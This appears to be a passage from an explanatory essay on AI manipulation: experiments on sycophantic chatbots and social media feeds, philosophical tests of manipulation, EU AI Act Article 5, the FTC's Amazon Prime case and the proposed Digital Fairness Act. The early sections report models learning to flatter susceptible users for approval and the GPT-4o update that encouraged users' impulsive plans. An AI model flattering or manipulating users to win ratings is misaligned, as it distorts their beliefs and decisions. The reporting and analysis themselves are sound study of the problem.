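The users were all simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad answers. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn if some users give such feedback, but not how many real users do. They also mostly show a model finding users whose approval it can win, without changing what those users want. Training over as many as ten turns of conversation was unstable and did not make the models clearly more harmful than training over one or two.

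### Sycophancy in chatbots that people use

A real case followed a few months later. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

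OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the measurements and released it. This is close to what Williams and colleagues had warned about, although the model flattered users generally, not just the susceptible ones. If it had flattered only one user in fifty, the problem would have been harder to notice, and the update would have attracted far fewer complaints and might have stayed in use much longer.

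There is also evidence from ordinary use that people reward some answers that may be bad for them. In early 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, or lead them to make judgements or take actions that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about relationships and other personal matters. Users rated conversations with more potential for such harm more favourably than others. The researchers used a model to classify the conversations and could not see what happened to users afterwards, so they measured potential harm, not actual harm.

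In a 2025 preprint, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then tested the effect on users in two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Participants who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

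That last finding is evidence for what the simulations had to assume. If people prefer a chatbot that tells them they were right, training on their ratings will make chatbots do so more often. The change in users was probably a change in their beliefs about who was to blame, and the experiments did not follow them long enough to show whether it lasted.

### Experiments on real feeds

Experiments on social media are much larger, but none of them isolates Russell's mechanism. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) used bots that first copied a real user's viewing history. One bot then kept copying the user, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. The bots that followed recommendations generally saw videos that were less partisan, with the largest gap for the most partisan users, and their viewing did not become more extreme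 over time. The most partisan users seem to have looked for partisan videos themselves. The experiment cannot show how they acquired that taste, or whether recommendations change attitudes, because bots have none. In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues reported experiments in which almost 9,000 people used a realistic copy of YouTube with slanted recommendations. The recommendations affected what people watched but had little effect on their political opinions in the short term.

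The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election, when academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of people who had agreed to take part. In a study of more than 20,000 people on each platform, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced Meta's usual ranking with a chronological feed for some users for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but the researchers found no significant effect on how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 Facebook users and found no measurable change in eight kinds of political attitude.

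These are good reasons to doubt that feeds quickly make adults more extreme. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of use, since most participants had already spent years with Meta's ranking before the experiment removed it. Their friends also kept their usual feeds, so the experiment would have missed any effect that spreads through a whole community. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues added that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ranking used for comparison differed somewhat from Meta's usual one.

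In a later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the platform's ranking with a chronological feed for about 800 users in early 2023. The ranking showed users more angry posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Users said they did not prefer the political posts it chose, so the output of a system trained on their clicks did not match their stated preferences.

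Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. The extension let them run the experiment, published in 2025, without X's permission. Showing people fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour made their feelings towards that party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and showing them more made those feelings about two points colder. The effect was small, but it appeared within ten days, and the researchers compare it with roughly three years of change in the American public.

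An experiment that Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported in 2026 may explain why the Meta studies found so little. In 2023 they randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to either the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative in some of their views, including which policies they thought most important and what they thought of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Their party loyalty and their hostility to the other side did not change. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change.

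According to the researchers, the ranked feed showed users more conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. When the ranking stopped, those users still saw the activists' posts, because a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows. An experiment that only switches the ranking off, as Meta's did, would miss this kind of influence. A recommender that later learned from the lists of accounts those users follow would treat the activists as the users' own choices.

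## Where the law draws the line at manipulation

X's ranked feed changed some users' political views, probably without their noticing. Whether that was manipulation depends on the definition. Most definitions place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative.

### What makes influence manipulative

Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, proposed in 2015 that an attempt to influence someone is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection and deliberation. Much depends on what counts as sufficient. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions graphic warnings about texting while driving, which give people no new information but do not clearly manipulate them.

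In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Secrecy matters because people cannot resist or consent to an influence they don't know about. This view is still common in AI research. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. But secrecy may not be necessary for manipulation. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point out that a guilt trip can work on someone who knows exactly what is going on.

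It is hard to apply a test of intention to software that learned to influence people without anyone asking it to. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider four elements of manipulation:

- **Incentives:** the system earns more reward in training if it changes people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Intent:** the system acts as if it were planning that change, and does so reliably instead of by accident. This makes no claim about whether it has a mind.
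- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** people would have been better off without the influence.

Carroll and colleagues do not combine incentive, intent, covertness and harm into a single definition of manipulation, because each raises problems. A system may have an incentive and never act on it, as Krueger and colleagues' experiments showed. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in software, and people disagree about which changes are harmful. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary, but are unsure what a person must be unaware of. For example, a user may know that a recommender is choosing her videos without knowing what it has learned about her.

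### The tests applied to a pension and a diet advertisement

Suppose an employer enrols a woman in a pension and writes to say she can opt out. Suppose also that a platform shows the diet advertisement from the earlier example to another woman, who has just deleted several photographs of herself, because it predicts that she is likely to subscribe.

| Test | Pension enrolment | Diet advertisement |
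|---|---|---|
| Too little appeal to reflection (Sunstein) | Partly, since it relies on inertia, but the letter invites her to decide | Probably, if it reaches her when she is too upset to think it over |
| Hidden, intentional use of a weakness (Susser and colleagues) | No, because the employer tells her about it | Hidden, but perhaps nobody intended it |
| Incentives | The government wants people to save more | More subscriptions help the advertisement win auctions |
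| Intent | Yes | Unclear, because the system predicts her response without necessarily planning to change her |
| Covertness | Low | High |
| Harm | Usually none, though some people would be better off outside the scheme | Depends on what the plan does to her |

The pension looks most questionable under Sunstein's test, because defaults work partly on people who never think about them. The advertisement looks worse under most of the tests, but it may not meet the definition of hidden influence, because neither the platform nor the diet company decided to exploit her. Under that definition, a company could avoid the charge of manipulation by not examining what its software had learned, which is a good reason to judge a system's intent by how it behaves, as Carroll and colleagues do.

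Claire Benn and Seth Lazar doubt that advertisements should be judged one at a time. Their paper "What's Wrong with Automated Influence" (2021) examines the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with messages that shape their behaviour. They consider objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation, and find each one stronger against the whole system than against any single interaction.

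A targeted message usually changes one person's chance of doing something only slightly, so that person may have little to complain about. But a company that slightly changes the chances of millions of people can get fairly predictable results across a population. Benn and Lazar call this "stochastic manipulation". They conclude that the main problem is legitimacy, because people never authorised the power companies have gained to shape their behaviour.

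This fits the small effects that most studies of advertising and nudging have found, though eBay's wasted advertising suggests companies often have less of this power than they think. It is more useful to a legislator deciding how much power platforms should have than to a judge deciding whether one diet advertisement was illegal.

### What Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all hold for the first ban, Article 5(1)(a), to apply.

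1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers both the developer and the organisation that deploys the system. HMRC's tax letters would fall outside the ban because they involved no AI.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission gives the example of a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data. It makes an exception for merely incidental behaviour if the developer has taken suitable precautions.
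3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Regulators will usually consider an average member of the targeted group, but can consider a particular person if the manipulation was personalised.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic.

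The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the system does not have to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's example is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes who are in serious financial trouble.

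Article 5(1)(b) would probably not protect the woman who deleted her photographs if she were an adult, because feeling low is not one of the vulnerabilities it lists. The Commission says loneliness is not one either, but that exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a). If she were 15, Article 5(1)(b) could apply. In either case the harm would have to be significant, so an unwanted subscription would probably not be enough, but an eating disorder could be.

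### Ordinary advertising and the size of the fines

The Commission does not regard advertising as manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it. It says lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. One example it gives of manipulation is an advertising system that secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy.

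Even that system would break Article 5 only if it was likely to cause significant harm. The Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the benefits outweigh the discomfort. The harm condition probably excludes more advertising from the ban than the definition of manipulation does.

A company that breaks Article 5 can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion. The Commission says that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

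The fines became enforceable on 2 August 2025, according to *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. No regulator appears to have fined anyone under either ban so far. Many member states were late in choosing the authorities to enforce the Act. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the bans mean.

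### Changes of taste that the article might miss

Franklin and colleagues object that Article 5 protects people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system might change someone's preferences without immediately affecting what that person does, and the harmful behaviour might come much later. They propose an explicit ban on AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences.

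The paper discusses the June 2023 draft, but the final Act still refers to behaviour. The final Act also omits a phrase from the draft that would have protected people from systems exploiting their "known or predicted personality traits", which Cambridge Analytica claimed to do.

Suppose a video app spends a year mixing betting clips into a man's football highlights, because people who get interested in betting watch more videos. He places no bets that year but comes to find betting exciting. The following year he opens a betting account and loses £5,000.

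The Commission's guidelines cover part of this case. They include harm that takes time to appear, as with addiction, and psychological harm that builds up gradually, so the delay would not exempt the app if the later harm was reasonably likely. They also mention influence on how people form their values, opinions and beliefs.

It is harder to show that the app impaired his ability to make an informed decision. In the earlier formula, the app changed U, his tastes, but may have left P(s), his beliefs, accurate. He may know the odds when he opens the account and want to bet anyway. Article 5(1)(a) is better suited to someone who bets because a chatbot misled him about his chances of winning. Franklin and colleagues are therefore right that there is a gap, though the guidelines make it smaller than it looked in 2023.

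### The case for judging behaviour

The main argument for limiting the law to behaviour is that regulators can observe it. A betting company has records of the man's deposits, and an experiment that withheld the clips from some users could show whether the clips caused more people to bet. But there is no record of what he wanted before he watched them. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a court could not infer his tastes from his choices without assuming how his choices reflected them, and the two sides would choose different assumptions.

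People's tastes also change without software, so a regulator would have to estimate what a person would have come to like without it. Carroll and colleagues ask what should happen if people would have become more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarised without the system. A government agency that decided which of those changes counted as distortion would have worrying power over political opinion.

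A ban could also be too broad. Franklin and colleagues define a preference so broadly that it would include most of what an advertisement or a good music teacher tries to change. Their proposed ban covers only purposeful and material distortion, but someone would still have to distinguish distortion from education. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises. This software would be useless if it could not change what pupils believe. When a fine can reach 7% of turnover, companies need to be able to predict what is illegal.

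These are good reasons not to fine companies merely for changing preferences, but weaker reasons for regulators to ignore such changes, because slow effects are also the easiest for a company to overlook or hide. Outside researchers rarely get access to the systems, and a platform that proved its own recommender was manipulative would damage its reputation.

A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires the largest platforms to assess risks from their recommender systems. Regulators could ask those platforms to give a random group of consenting users a different feed for a year or more, then compare both what the groups want and what they watch. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. These questions draw on people's meta-preferences.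 The answers would be useful evidence even if they could not be the basis for a fine.

### Sludge, dark patterns and Amazon Prime

American consumer law can deal with some manipulation without defining it. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, sued Amazon, accusing it of signing people up for its Prime subscription without their proper consent and making it hard for them to cancel.

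The lawsuit concerned "dark patterns", a term the designer Harry Brignull coined in 2010 for interfaces that trick people into doing things. Dark patterns overlap with sludge. A slow cancellation process is both, because it uses needless effort to keep people paying. A false claim that only one room is left is a dark pattern but not sludge, because it hurries people instead of slowing them down. A badly written benefits form may be sludge even if nobody meant to trick anyone.

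According to the FTC, Amazon made the option to buy something without joining Prime harder to find than the option to join. A customer who wanted to cancel online had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon internally called this process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. It simplified the process shortly before the FTC sued, and denied breaking the law.

The FTC's case against Amazon relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. Under that law, an online seller that charges customers repeatedly unless they cancel must disclose the terms before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking payment details before disclosing the terms. Amazon settled about a week later, a few days into the trial, for $2.5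 billion without admitting wrongdoing.

The settlement required Amazon to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. Amazon also had to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. In total, Amazon had to pay about 0.4% of its 2024 revenue, far below the 7% maximum fine for violating Article 5.

The FTC had an easier task than a regulator would have under Article 5. A judge could look at Amazon's screens and see when the terms appeared. The FTC did not have to show that Amazon used AI or that any one customer suffered significant harm, because small losses to millions of people were enough. This approach works well when a company hides information or changes how much effort a choice takes. It would not help the man who learned to love betting, since he might read every term and gladly agree.

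As with pension enrolment, no one could tell from Amazon's subscription records alone whether a customer had wanted to stay or had given up on the third page of the cancellation process.

### The Digital Fairness Act

EU law already bans dark patterns on online platforms, and the Commission says they can also break Article 5 when they are likely to cause significant harm. They remain common. A 2022 study for the Commission, cited in Computer Weekly's *EU law could usher in transformative change to digital ecosystems*, found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers.

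On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. As of December 2026, the European Parliament and member states have yet to agree on it and have no set timetable, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). Even if Parliament and the member states agreed during 2027, companies would not have to comply until 2028.

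The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act lists 52 practices that would always count as unfair. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives examples of the dark patterns it would ban, including false claims that a product is running out, buttons that shame people for refusing an offer, and pre-ticked boxes. The ban on pre-ticked boxes would stop sellers from using much the same technique as automatic pension enrolment, which is meant to benefit the person enrolled rather than a seller.

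Other rules would cover software that shops for people. If an AI agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, the agent would have to disclose this and get the customer's confirmation, even if she had told it to buy without asking. Regulators could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for large-scale breaches.

*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that companies including Apple, Google and TikTok argued during the consultation that existing law already dealt with these harms. Some members of the European Parliament think the proposal is too weak, particularly on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, which encourage people to keep using an app.

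These rules come closest to addressing Franklin and colleagues' concern about slow changes in what people want. A regulator could check whether an app has an off switch for autoplay without proving that autoplay changed anyone's tastes. But the Commission proposes only that adults must be able to turn such features off. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak called this a "historic mistake", and that the Social Democrats want the features off by default.

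The evidence from pensions suggests that this default will matter a great deal. At the American firm, at least a third of employees kept whichever default they were given, even though it affected their retirement savings. Users probably care less about an autoplay setting, so most are likely to leave it on if it starts on.
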